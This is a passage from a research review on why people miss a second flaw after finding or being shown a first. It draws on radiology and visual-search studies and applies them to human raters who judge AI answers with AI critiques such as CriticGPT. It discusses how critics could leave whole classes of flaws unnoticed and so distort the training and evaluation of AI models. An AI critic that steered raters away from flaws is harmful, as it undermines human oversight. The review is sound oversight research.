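Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because people still missed some second items when both were identical. An early laboratory study by Fleck's team also found the effect with two equally faint targets. The evidence for the similarity theory from radiology is weaker. In a study of X-rays from accident victims, a first fracture interfered less with detecting a second when both were minor than when one was major. The people reading the X-rays may have been looking for more fractures as obvious as the first. But subtle fractures also demand more effort, so the result fits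 a theory based on limited attention equally well, as Adamo and colleagues point out.

Where people find the first target may matter too. Henderson, Birch-Hurst and Clark (2026), in *From Detection to Disruption*, recorded the eye movements of 178 adults searching for two targets. People began by surveying the whole scene, but didn't survey it again when they started looking for the second target. The researchers suggest that finding the first target biased people toward some parts of the scene, which made the rest of their search less efficient. Similarly, someone reading a text might continue down the page from the first flaw and never return to the paragraphs above it.

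### Attention and memory taken up by the first find

People can also keep searching, look at the second target and still not recognize it. According to the resource depletion theory, this happens because the first target keeps using attention and working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. Cain and Mitroff found support for this in a letter-search task, where people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they had found it.

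Clutter provides a more indirect test. In the doctoral dissertation *Grabbing Your Attention* (2016), Adamo examined whether people missed more letters when other shapes crowded around them. Clutter hardly affected how often people missed a display's only target, but they missed more second targets as the clutter around those targets increased. If finding the first target had not affected their attention, clutter should have mattered equally in both cases. In another group's experiment, moving the items around also increased misses of second targets.

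Part of the effect may be a brief lapse in attention after finding the first target. When people watch a rapid sequence of letters or pictures, they often identify one target but miss another that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds later, an effect called the attentional blink. Adamo found a similar lapse when people moved their eyes freely around a display. They were worse at detecting a second target if they looked at it between 135 and 405 milliseconds after finding the first, or after glancing back at it. At four fixations a second, this would affect only the next one or two places they looked, so the lapse can explain a miss only when the second target is in one of those places.

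Adamo also compared each person's attentional blink in a separate task with their misses in the letter search. People who took longer to recover from the blink missed more second targets, as did people who were worse at sustaining attention. But the depth of the blink, or how much accuracy a person lost during it, didn't reliably predict their misses. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the theory, in which people who lose the most attention to a first target should miss the most second targets.

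Radiologists looked for a long time at abnormalities they went on to miss, which fits the resource depletion theory better than it fits early stopping. But this doesn't show that attention was the problem, because a reader who has become more cautious would also look at an abnormality and not report it. Adamo and colleagues note that nobody had tested the theory explicitly in radiology, and they criticize it for not specifying why a target would keep using attention after a person has found it.

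### The attentional template theory

People searching for something hold a description of it in mind, which psychologists call an attentional template, and their attention goes to things that match it. To explain why the second target is missed, Adamo first suggested in 2016 that a found target becomes the new template, an idea called the "Flux Capacitor theory". The 2021 review developed this into the attentional template theory.

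The theory links the other explanations in a sequence. A person recognizes the first target and holds it in working memory as an example of what to look for. This draws their attention to similar targets and leaves less capacity for recognizing others. After a while the example fades from working memory or moves into long-term memory, and the search returns to normal. People who stop before then miss more because the example is still interfering with their search. The theory therefore predicts that people will miss more second targets the more these differ from the first, and that this effect will shrink as people search for longer.

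*The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) tested this in four experiments with T- and L-shaped targets. People missed more second targets when these differed from the first in shape and rotation, but only in searches of a second or less. In one experiment, the researchers also recorded the P300, an electrical response in the brain that accompanies the recognition of a target. It was smaller when the second target differed from the first. When people found only one target, the response was the same whether or not the display contained another, which suggests that their brains had not registered the missed target as a target.

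The 2023 mammogram study gave the theory mixed support, since only the students missed more second lesions when these differed in kind from the first. The search times fit the theory better. After finding the first lesion, students took 5.8 seconds to find a second of the same kind and 10.8 seconds to find one of the other kind, while experienced readers took 3.9 and 5.7 seconds. Adamo and colleagues suggest that experienced readers switch templates sooner because they know that masses and calcifications can occur together. The search times exclude anyone who never found a second lesion of the same kind or never found one of the other kind, so they describe only the more successful searchers.

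It isn't clear how long a template lasts. Its influence was gone after about a second in the letter displays, while the mammogram readers were still slower to find a different lesion several seconds after the first. The mammograms were harder to search, which could account for some of the difference. But if the influence normally lasts only a second, it can explain few of the misses in a search that continues for half a minute.

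People also miss some targets simply because the targets are faint. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, showed 22 people the same letter displays twice. If misses were random, someone who misses a target 20% of the time would miss it both times in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In displays with one clear and one faint target, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, almost double the 6.8% expected by chance. The excess came mainly from the faint targets. Rereading an answer may therefore help a rater find flaws missed by chance, but it will help less with flaws that are well hidden.

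### What the explanations predict for raters

There is some reason to expect similar errors in text. Wolfe (2024) treats missed typos in manuscripts and missed tumors in X-rays as examples of the same problem, in which people miss things that are visible. But readers often can't see a flaw in an answer until they work out what a sentence or a line of code implies. Early stopping and low expectations don't depend on how a target looks, so they are the most likely explanations to carry over to text. A bias toward flaws of the same type is also plausible, given the result with guns and bullets.

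The millisecond lapse is unlikely to matter, because a rater who notices a flaw usually stops to think about it or type a comment, and the lapse will be over before they read on. The one-second bias in the letter displays may be too short to matter for the same reason, although a rater could remain preoccupied with one type of flaw for much longer.

A rating tool's ordinary logs contain less information than eye tracking. They can show that a passage never appeared on the rater's screen, so the rater couldn't have read it there. If the passage did appear, the logs don't show whether the rater skimmed it, failed to understand it, or considered it and accepted it. They also can't be used to identify a miss unless the developer already knows where the flaws are, for example because someone planted them.

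The table gives predictions for raters who find the first flaw themselves, based on the studies of images and letters. None of its entries is a finding about people reading text.

| Possible cause | Prediction for a rater reading text | Trace in the logs | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Misses flaws in parts of the answer not yet read | Little time between the first recorded flaw and the verdict; later passages barely on screen | Ask for a full read-through before the verdict |
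| Expecting no second flaw | Misses more second flaws when most answers in a batch have only one | Time spent after the first flaw falls over the course of the batch | Include more answers with several flaws, and tell raters how common they are |
| Searching for more of the same | Finds more wording problems after the first, but misses a security flaw | Runs of reports of one type; normal total time | Have raters check for each type of flaw separately |
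| Staying near the first find | Misses flaws above the place where the first one was | No scrolling back to the top after the first report | Restart from the beginning after recording a flaw |
| Attention and memory taken up | Misses second flaws mainly in dense or complicated passages | Normal time on the passage with the missed flaw | Let the rater record the first flaw and then hide or repair it |
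| First flaw acts as a template | Misses different flaws mainly just after the first find | Reports of other types come only after a delay | Pause before reading on, then name a different type of flaw to look for |
| Higher decision threshold | Notices doubtful flaws but doesn't report them | Normal reading time; fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits | Let raters record doubts with low confidence |
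| Lapse of under half a second | Little or no effect | Too brief to show up | None needed |

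## What changes when a machine marks the finding in a medical image

In the experiments described so far, people found the first target themselves, whereas a critic points out a flaw for the rater. A closer parallel is computer-aided detection in radiology, where software marks suspicious places in a medical image for the reader to check. Like a flagged flaw, a mark could help or hinder the rest of the search.

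### Unmarked abnormalities beside marked ones

Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether marks would make readers less likely to overlook a second abnormality. Sixteen readers looked at 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added simulated lung nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed another abnormality. A white dot on a small printed copy of the X-ray marked each nodule's location. The researchers placed the dots themselves, so the dots were always right. Readers ticked a box to accept or reject each dot, and then listed anything else they found. Their task was similar to that of a rater who accepts or rejects each point in a critique before judging the whole answer.

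With the dots' help, readers reported 49 nodules, compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without dots (p < 0.01). But they were still less accurate about the other abnormalities when a nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve for those abnormalities fell from 0.68 to 0.65 (one-tailed p < 0.05). This area is the chance that a reader will rate an abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a normal one, so the nodule and its dot together made readers misjudge about three more of every hundred such pairs.

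That drop alone can't show the effect of the dots, because each dot came with a nodule. The researchers therefore compared it with the drop in the earlier experiment, where readers had to find the nodules unaided, and found no significant difference (p = 0.52). Pointing out the nodule evidently didn't eliminate satisfaction of search, but with so few readers and such a small drop, the comparison could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

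Readers with dots also seemed to want more evidence before they reported the other abnormalities, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Berbaum and Caldwell suggest that these readers may have searched less. Greater caution would produce the same pattern, as in the forest study.

A later experiment with CT scans was more encouraging. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) had 15 trainee radiologists read 51 chest scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. The trainees read the scans with and without other kinds of abnormality. In a further session, they reread the scans with the other abnormalities, now with simulated marks on the nodules. With the marks, they were much more accurate at detecting nodules and no less accurate at detecting the unmarked abnormalities, which they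 also found sooner.

This comes close to the ideal test for critiques, in which only the flagging varies, but the session with marks was a repeat, so practice or memory of the scans could have hidden a small harm from the marks. The trainees were also no worse at finding nodules when other abnormalities were present, so there was no satisfaction of search for the marks to reduce or increase. Schartz and colleagues suggest that this was because the trainees found so few nodules in the first place.

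The two experiments may differ because the marks saved different amounts of work. On the X-rays, readers found most of the nodules without help, so the dots saved them little searching. The CT nodules were much harder to find. When the trainees read only scans without other abnormalities, they detected nodules much better, which suggests that searching for everything at once had overstretched them. Marks on the nodules may have relieved them of the hardest part of the task. If so, a critic could free a rater to look for other problems by pointing out a hidden bug, but would help very little by pointing out an easy-to-spot flaw such as a clumsy error message.

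### Misplaced boxes and missing boxes

The marks in both chest experiments were perfect, but real software sometimes marks healthy tissue and sometimes misses a cancer. Psychologists at the University of Warwick have studied the effects of these errors by showing mammograms to people without medical training. Their images contained at most one cancer, so the results can't show whether one finding makes people miss another. But they found that a mark in the wrong place misdirects people and that people trust the absence of a mark too much, and both problems could also occur with a critique.

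*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) was the first of these studies. People missed few cancers when the software marked them correctly. When it marked healthy tissue instead, or marked nothing, people missed more cancers than they did without the software. They also raised more false alarms when a mark appeared on an image with no cancer.

To tell whether marks make people miss more of the unmarked cancers, we need to compare them with people who had no software. Suppose people miss 30% of cancers unaided. With software that marks 60% of the cancers, they miss only 10% of the marked ones and still miss 30% of the rest. The gap between marked and unmarked cancers is 20 points, but people are no worse at finding the unmarked ones than they were without software. Now suppose they become careless and miss 50% of the unmarked cancers. Overall they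 miss 26% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%), which is still better than 30%. A developer who looked only at the total would not notice that people had become much worse at finding unmarked cancers. Similarly, a critic could increase the total number of flaws raters find while making them worse at finding the flaws it doesn't point out.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) looked more closely at the effect of misplaced marks. The researchers pasted masses into real mammograms of healthy breasts and drew a red box on some of the images. Of the images with a mass, 60% had the box in the right place, 20% had it elsewhere and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. In the first experiment, 40 people each judged 400 images, half of which had a mass, either cancerous or benign. They missed the fewest masses when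 the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong place.

Some reluctance to report a cancer is reasonable when there is no box. The proportions in two later experiments, one with common cancers and one with rare cancers, show how much a box, or its absence, should have told participants:

| What the participant sees | Chance of a cancer when half of all images have one | Chance of a cancer when one image in ten has one |
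|---|---|---|
| Any image, before looking for a box | 100 in 200 (50%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
| No box | 20 in 95 (21%) | 20 in 695 (3%) |
| A box around healthy tissue | 20 in 45 (44%) | 20 in 245 (8%) |

A box around healthy tissue lowers the chance of a cancer only slightly, so a person who has checked the box and found nothing should search the rest of the image almost as carefully as if there were no software. The first experiment had the same proportions as the one with common cancers, yet people missed the most masses in images where the box marked healthy tissue. Sensible use of the odds can't explain that. However, participants received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn the odds.

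The count of misses may understate the problem. Participants pressed a key to say whether a mass was present, but didn't show where it was. Someone who mistook the healthy tissue in the box for a mass would have given the right answer without seeing the real one. Sensitivity, which takes such false alarms into account, was lowest with misplaced boxes in all three experiments.

The box also affected how people judged the masses they reported. In the first experiment, people who reported a mass then had to say whether it was cancerous or benign, and they more often called a cancer benign when the box was somewhere else. Kunar and Watson have found this in some of their other experiments, but not all. Similarly, a rater could read the faulty path check in the file-opening code and decide that it must be harmless because the critic had flagged something else.

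Eye tracking suggests that people also search less when they have marks. In a 2012 study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, untrained people looked for targets in noisy images, and those with marks looked at a smaller share of the display than those without. This happened in both experiments, but those with marks missed significantly more unmarked targets in only one. Looking at less of the display therefore doesn't always mean finding less, perhaps because some of what people skip wouldn't have helped them much.

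Some evidence suggests that trained readers also rely too much on marks. Kunar and Watson cite a study by Zheng's team in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas of mammograms, and another study in which more experienced readers relied less on the marks. The laboratory participants were students who typically answered in under two seconds, although they had ten. A rater who spends many minutes on an answer has more time to notice what a critique left out, so the effect may differ in size for raters even if it is in the same direction.

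Such losses could help explain why computer-aided detection has had mixed results in practice. In a large study of screening centers, Lehman's team found that radiologists read digital mammograms no better with the software than without it. Losses on unmarked cancers may have offset the gains on marked ones, but weak software could produce the same result.

### Warning people that the marks can be wrong

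Warning raters that the critic makes mistakes may not make them miss fewer flaws. In their first experiment, Kunar and Watson told half of the participants that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Both groups read their message in bold red type and saw a reminder before they began. Which message they read made no measurable difference to misses or false alarms.

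The second experiment used much stronger wording and only cancerous masses. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them. The other read that the boxes were often incorrect, that people rely on them instead of searching properly, and that participants should ignore them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image (p = 0.03). It did not miss more cancers when the boxes marked them correctly.

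The evidence that the warning affected misses is weak. The researchers calculated that the data were only about twice as likely if the warning made a difference as if it made none. The evidence that it improved sensitivity with misplaced boxes was much stronger, at about 36 to 1. But no group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference could come from telling the other group to trust the boxes.

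When there was no box at all, the warned group still missed about as many cancers as the other group. This makes sense, because someone told to ignore the boxes has nothing to ignore when none appears. It suggests that warning raters about a critic's false complaints might not make them search harder for flaws the critic failed to mention. A warning about omissions might work better, but Kunar and Watson didn't test one.

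In the third experiment, only one image in ten contained a cancer. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reliably reduced misses. This matters for critics because serious flaws become rarer as AI models improve. People did not completely ignore the boxes in any of the experiments. Even those told to ignore them missed fewer cancers when a box was in the right place.

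Kunar and Watson attribute this to bright boxes capturing attention automatically. They also point out that the boxes were right often enough for people to learn that looking at them was useful. The second explanation would apply to a written critique, because a critique can be worth reading without being visually striking.

### A message beside the image

A critique usually appears next to an answer. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a similar layout by replacing the red box with a short message beside the mammogram. If people relied too much on the software only because the boxes captured their attention, removing the boxes should have solved the problem.

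Across four experiments, 152 people each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. Detection software gave a warning for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy images. Overall, people missed more cancers when the software gave no warning, and raised more false alarms when it gave a false one. The experiments had no comparison group without software, so the extra misses don't prove that a missing warning made people worse than they would have been unaided.

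The four experiments differed in the wording of the message and in whether every image had one. In two of them, the software showed a message only when it detected a possible cancer. The message was "Cancer Present" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, and those without a warning were marked either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

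The all-clear added no information. In all four experiments, 10 of the 190 images without a warning (about 5%) had a cancer, whether the software showed an all-clear or nothing. Yet people missed more cancers overall when every image had a message (p = 0.007), and the gap in misses between cancers with and without a warning was larger (p < 0.001). People were also less willing to report a cancer after an all-clear than after no message. If raters respond in the same way, ending a critique with "no other problems found" could do more harm than stopping after the last flaw.

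The effect of the warning's wording is harder to interpret. People missed the fewest cancers when the software showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others, and false alarms did not increase. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics. However, the firmer wording widened the gap in misses between cancers with and without a warning. And in the experiment with "Cancer Likely" and no all-clear, people missed more cancers with the warning than without it, which the researchers couldn't explain. That result makes the tentative wording look worse, so it is too early to conclude that critics should state their complaints more confidently.

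The messages seem to have worked mainly by changing how much evidence people wanted before reporting a cancer. People were much more willing to report one after a warning, but their sensitivity was not significantly different overall (p = 0.10). The red boxes had clearly affected sensitivity too. This difference makes sense, because a box shows people where to look, while a general message only changes how suspicious they are. A written critique can do both, since it often names a particular line or sentence. It could draw raters' attention away from other passages, as a box does, and also make them reluctant to report doubts about passages it doesn't mention.

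Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before the marks appeared.

### Reading with current AI

Newer software may mark more cancers correctly, but it can still mislead doctors when it misses one. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) compared doctors' readings of chest X-rays before and after they saw the output of a commercial AI system. The AI helped the doctors detect lung cancers, but the paper also describes a case in which a doctor correctly identified a cancer and then withdrew the finding because the AI hadn't marked it. The doctor had already seen the cancer, so neither a shorter search nor distraction can explain the error. In other examples, the AI marked cancers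 that doctors had missed, and the doctors added them to their findings.

In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) recommend that radiologists use AI as a second reader because it doesn't get tired or distracted, but also treat it as a possible cause of missed findings. In one case they describe, a radiologist read a mammogram as normal on a busy day, and software later marked an area that turned out to be cancer. They also warn about satisfaction of search, noting that between 6% and 60% of breast cancers may involve more than one tumor. They advise surveying the whole image before concentrating on the main finding, and searching again afterwards. But they present no data on whether an AI mark makes a radiologist more likely to overlook a second tumor.

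*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes how an earlier report and an AI score could lead a radiologist to miss a second finding. In its example, an ultrasound scan at another clinic shows a suspicious lesion in a woman's left breast. An AI system then gives the same lesion a high risk score on her mammogram. The radiologist agrees, stops searching and misses a small cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the right breast. The article calls this "satisfaction of report", in which a reader accepts an earlier report without independently reassessing the case.

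The example resembles the rater's situation more closely than the Warwick experiments do, because the marked lesion is real and a second one is present. But it is an illustration and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, since the ultrasound report had already directed the radiologist to the same lesion. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give radiologists the same mammogram and ultrasound report with and without the AI's mark, and compare how often they find the deposits in the other breast.

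## What happened when raters of AI answers were shown critiques

In the main experiments with critiques of AI answers, people found more flaws with a critic's help than without it. None of these experiments separately reports how often people found the flaws that the critique left out, so none directly tests whether pointing out one flaw makes people miss others. Several contain indirect evidence, and one produced public data that would allow a direct test.

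### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues had raters review short summaries of stories, news and encyclopedia articles. Each summary covered one aspect of the text, such as the setting of a story, and raters had to write down as many different flaws as they could think of. Raters who got help also saw up to eight comments from an AI model, each describing one alleged flaw. They could adopt a comment with a click and then edit it, but edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

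The critiques also changed the raters' overall judgments. When an AI model wrote the summary, raters found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale when they saw critiques.

Raters who saw critiques took most of the flaws they recorded from the critic. By the paper's rough proportions, for every 100 flaws that raters recorded without critiques, raters with critiques recorded about 150, adopting about 100 from the critic and writing about 50 themselves. They may have written fewer of their own because they searched less. But the critic had probably already listed many of the flaws they would have found, and the totals can't separate the two explanations.

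The time raters took is also hard to interpret. In an earlier trial, they spent about 6.3 minutes on each summary whether they saw eight comments or none, and recorded 1.31 flaws per summary with the comments and 0.74 without. Reading and checking the comments took up part of that time, so they may have had less left for their own search, but adopting a comment also saved them some writing.

Raters sometimes accept false complaints, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily a better one. To check whether raters were finding real flaws, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a serious but well-hidden flaw, and to describe that flaw. The writers later checked whether raters had found it. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. About the same share of their complaints was valid (71% with critiques and 73% without).

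The 45% combines summaries in which the critic pointed out the seeded flaw with summaries in which it didn't. If the critic pointed it out in 30% of the summaries and raters always accepted the comment, they would have found the flaw in only about 21% of the rest, less than the 27% they found without help. If the critic pointed it out in 20% of the summaries instead, they would have found it in about 31% of the rest. So even though raters improved overall, they could have become either better or worse at finding flaws the critic didn't point out.

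One result does count against suppression. In the same misleading summaries, raters recorded 0.24 "valid and novel" flaws per summary with the critic's help and 0.18 without, where "novel" seems to mean a flaw other than the one the writer had planted. If the critic's comments had made raters stop looking, this number might have fallen. However, it appears to include comments that raters adopted from the critic as well as flaws they found themselves.

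The difference is also well within the margin of error. The standard errors are 0.06 with help and 0.05 without. If we treat the two figures as independent, the data are consistent with anything from half as many of these flaws to more than twice as many.

### Bugs in code

For the CriticGPT trials, McAleese and colleagues used two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some by editing code that ChatGPT had written. To keep these subtle, they checked that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The others were ChatGPT's own errors, which a rater had already caught during ordinary labeling. These were more natural but easier to find.

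Some reviewers wrote a critique from scratch, while others started from one by CriticGPT and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing whether a person, CriticGPT or both had written them. They judged whether each critique was comprehensive, with no severe omissions, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing bad comments. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those written by people alone. For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's critique to the unassisted one in 62.8%.

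Even if the reviewers had searched as thoroughly with a critique as without one, we would expect them to add only slightly to the share of bugs CriticGPT caught. Suppose CriticGPT catches 80% of the bugs and a reviewer independently catches 25%. Together they would catch 85% (1 − 0.2 × 0.75), and a gain of five percentage points would be easy to miss. The gain would be smaller still if reviewers mostly found the same bugs as CriticGPT, or if they deleted some correct comments along with the false ones.

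Reviewers often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They might have stopped looking for further bugs, or CriticGPT might have left them little to add. To find out, we would need to compare how often reviewers with and without CriticGPT's critique caught the bugs it missed. McAleese and colleagues don't report this comparison. They warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing others.

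Another trial used answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT found a problem in one, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. The comparison is uneven because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. The trial also couldn't reveal flaws that CriticGPT had missed.

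### Answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) asked people with relevant education to rate AI answers on eight qualities, including accuracy, completeness and tone. For each quality, GPT-4 wrote a comment that either agreed the answer was good in that respect or explained what was wrong. For qualities that depended on scientific content, it could quote Wikipedia to support its objections.

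The researchers also wrote 30 test examples with one known issue each. At least two of the three raters who saw each example found the issue in 77% of the examples with GPT-4's comments and 60% without them, a difference of about five examples. Because each example had only one known issue, the test can't show whether finding one issue makes raters miss another.

The climate study could have shown how raters respond when the critic approves of a flawed answer, since GPT-4's comment on the quality being rated amounted to an all-clear if it overlooked the problem. In the mammogram experiments, people missed more cancers overall when images without a warning carried an explicit all-clear. The climate study doesn't report separately how often raters found the issues that GPT-4 had missed. Bulian and colleagues do caution that GPT-4's help may reveal some issues and not others.

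Working with a critic may have made raters better at finding issues on their own. Raters who had never received help reported the fewest issues in GPT-4's answers, and raters with help reported the most. Those who had received help in earlier studies but now worked without it reported a number in between. Bulian and colleagues suggest that these raters had learned what to look for.

If that is right, a critic could make raters better at finding flaws it doesn't mention. But the researchers compared different groups of raters, who may have differed in other ways. They also had no set of known flaws to check the raters' reports against, so the raters with earlier experience may just have become more willing to report flaws.

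### Choosing between two answers

Most of these raters listed flaws or rated one answer at a time. Two trials in which raters chose between answers, as they do for preference labels, found little benefit from AI critiques.

Saunders and colleagues tried comparisons before they turned to listing flaws. They checked each rater's choices against the combined judgment of five people working without help. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate, while critiques written by the model brought small improvements that could have been due to chance. They dropped this approach because measuring an effect required too much labeling.

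McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly change their accuracy. The researchers suspect the critic couldn't spot the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but used much less computation on the critiques.

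If they are right, this trial is a rough test of whether critiques make raters miss flaws the critiques don't mention. The critiques would usually have left out the decisive bug, yet the contractors who read them were not measurably worse at choosing. A large suppression effect should have reduced their accuracy, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed, especially if the critic caught a few of the bugs and so offset the harm.

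### When the AI also gives a verdict

More recent experiments measured how people respond when an AI system is wrong, although the systems mostly gave answers or verdicts rather than lists of flaws. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help with fact-checking, each on a separate group of raters. The table shows results for the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
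|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than without help |

The fuller forms of help were the most useful when the AI's verdict was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. Quoted evidence helped less but did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. A critique usually resembles the fuller forms because it tells the rater what is wrong and why.

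The raters gave a single verdict on each sentence, so the experiment couldn't test whether flagging one flaw makes raters miss another. The nearest equivalent to an unflagged flaw is an inaccurate sentence that the AI called accurate, but the table's last column combines these cases with accurate sentences that the AI called inaccurate.

The effect of the help also changed as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quoted evidence no longer made them more accurate, and the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate than no help at all (p = 0.004). The AI was right on only about 60% of those sentences, so following it was more likely to reduce the accuracy of skilled raters. Testing a critic on new raters may therefore mislead a developer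 about its effect a few months later.

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect developers to keep using human judgments to help train AI raters and evaluate the resulting models, even if those raters take over the labeling of training data. A critic that kept people from noticing some class of flaw could therefore distort both the training and the evaluation.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model's confidence was low, this raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. It doesn't meet the stricter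 definition that Jain's team used, because participants did no worse with help than without it.

Participants also gave the first suggestion too much weight and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. A rater might likewise take the first complaint in a critique more seriously than the later ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowdworkers anchored on an AI model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labeling task. Specialists might resist such suggestions better.

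Xu's team also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and having people answer those the model was unsure about. This didn't improve accuracy when the task was to judge whether an AI was deceiving someone. The model had produced questions about the content of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A critique that lists only factual slips could leave out the main problem in the same way. But the result is weak evidence about what people noticed, because the model assembled the final answers from their responses.

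A shared critique might also make raters' judgments more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One research paper is far too little to establish an effect, though the researchers treat excessive anchoring as a problem that designers of critiques need to solve. Such an effect would matter for preference labels because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

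Raters may need more than a chance to check the AI's work to catch its errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In another, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

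People's attitudes to AI also seem to matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined how annotators corrected tables of emissions data that AI had already labeled. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, perhaps to save work, and those with a more favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. The accuracy of the AI's labels in the first three tables did not affect how annotators treated the next seven. Seeing a few of a critic's mistakes early on may therefore do little to make raters more careful.

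### Material for a direct test

OpenAI published the data from the summary experiment, including the critic's comments, the raters' own complaints and the descriptions of the seeded flaws. One rater reviewed each misleading summary with the critic's comments, and another reviewed it without them. For the summaries in which the critic missed the seeded flaw, a researcher could compare how often the two groups of raters found it. Both groups read the same summaries, so differences in difficulty wouldn't bias the comparison. If the raters who saw the comments found fewer of these flaws, the comments probably made them worse at finding what the critic had missed.

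This analysis would measure the combined effect of distraction and of raters' assumption that the critic would have mentioned any other flaws. To separate the two, researchers need answers with several known flaws, so that they can choose which ones a critique mentions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of long AI answers and other worked solutions in which experts have marked or described errors. The topics include medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language.

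In one collection of AI answers, experts checked every sentence. Its surgery section has 212 usable answers, with 568 sentences that most of the experts judged to be flawed, or about 2.7 per answer. A researcher could write a critique that flags one flawed sentence, then compare how often raters find another flawed sentence with and without the critique.

The answers don't come in matched sets, so a researcher would have to create these by correcting flawed sentences. The two flaws in a test should also be independent, because one error may follow from another. If an answer names the wrong artery and therefore describes the wrong operation, flagging the first mistake would help raters find the second. The raters would also need to know enough about surgery to find at least some of the flaws without help.

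Recchia and colleagues note that studies of AI-assisted judging have mostly checked whether people reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the error. The difference is especially clear in a set of programming tasks where each argument correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but gives faulty reasons. Human experts identified the flaw in the argument in only 26% of cases, and the best AI model in 40%. Part of the difficulty may be that the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was.

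A rater faces a similar task when a critique is right that an answer is wrong but misses its real bug. If the rater rejects the answer, the label is correct but doesn't show that the bug was missed.

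## What happened when reviewers of code and text started from someone else's comments

Programmers often review code that a colleague or an AI tool has already commented on, and translators often correct text in which software has marked likely errors. Researchers have planted flaws in such material and counted how many of the flaws people still found. These experiments are better evidence about unflagged flaws than the trials with AI answers, because some report separately how often people caught a flaw nobody had pointed out.

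### Developers who began with an AI review

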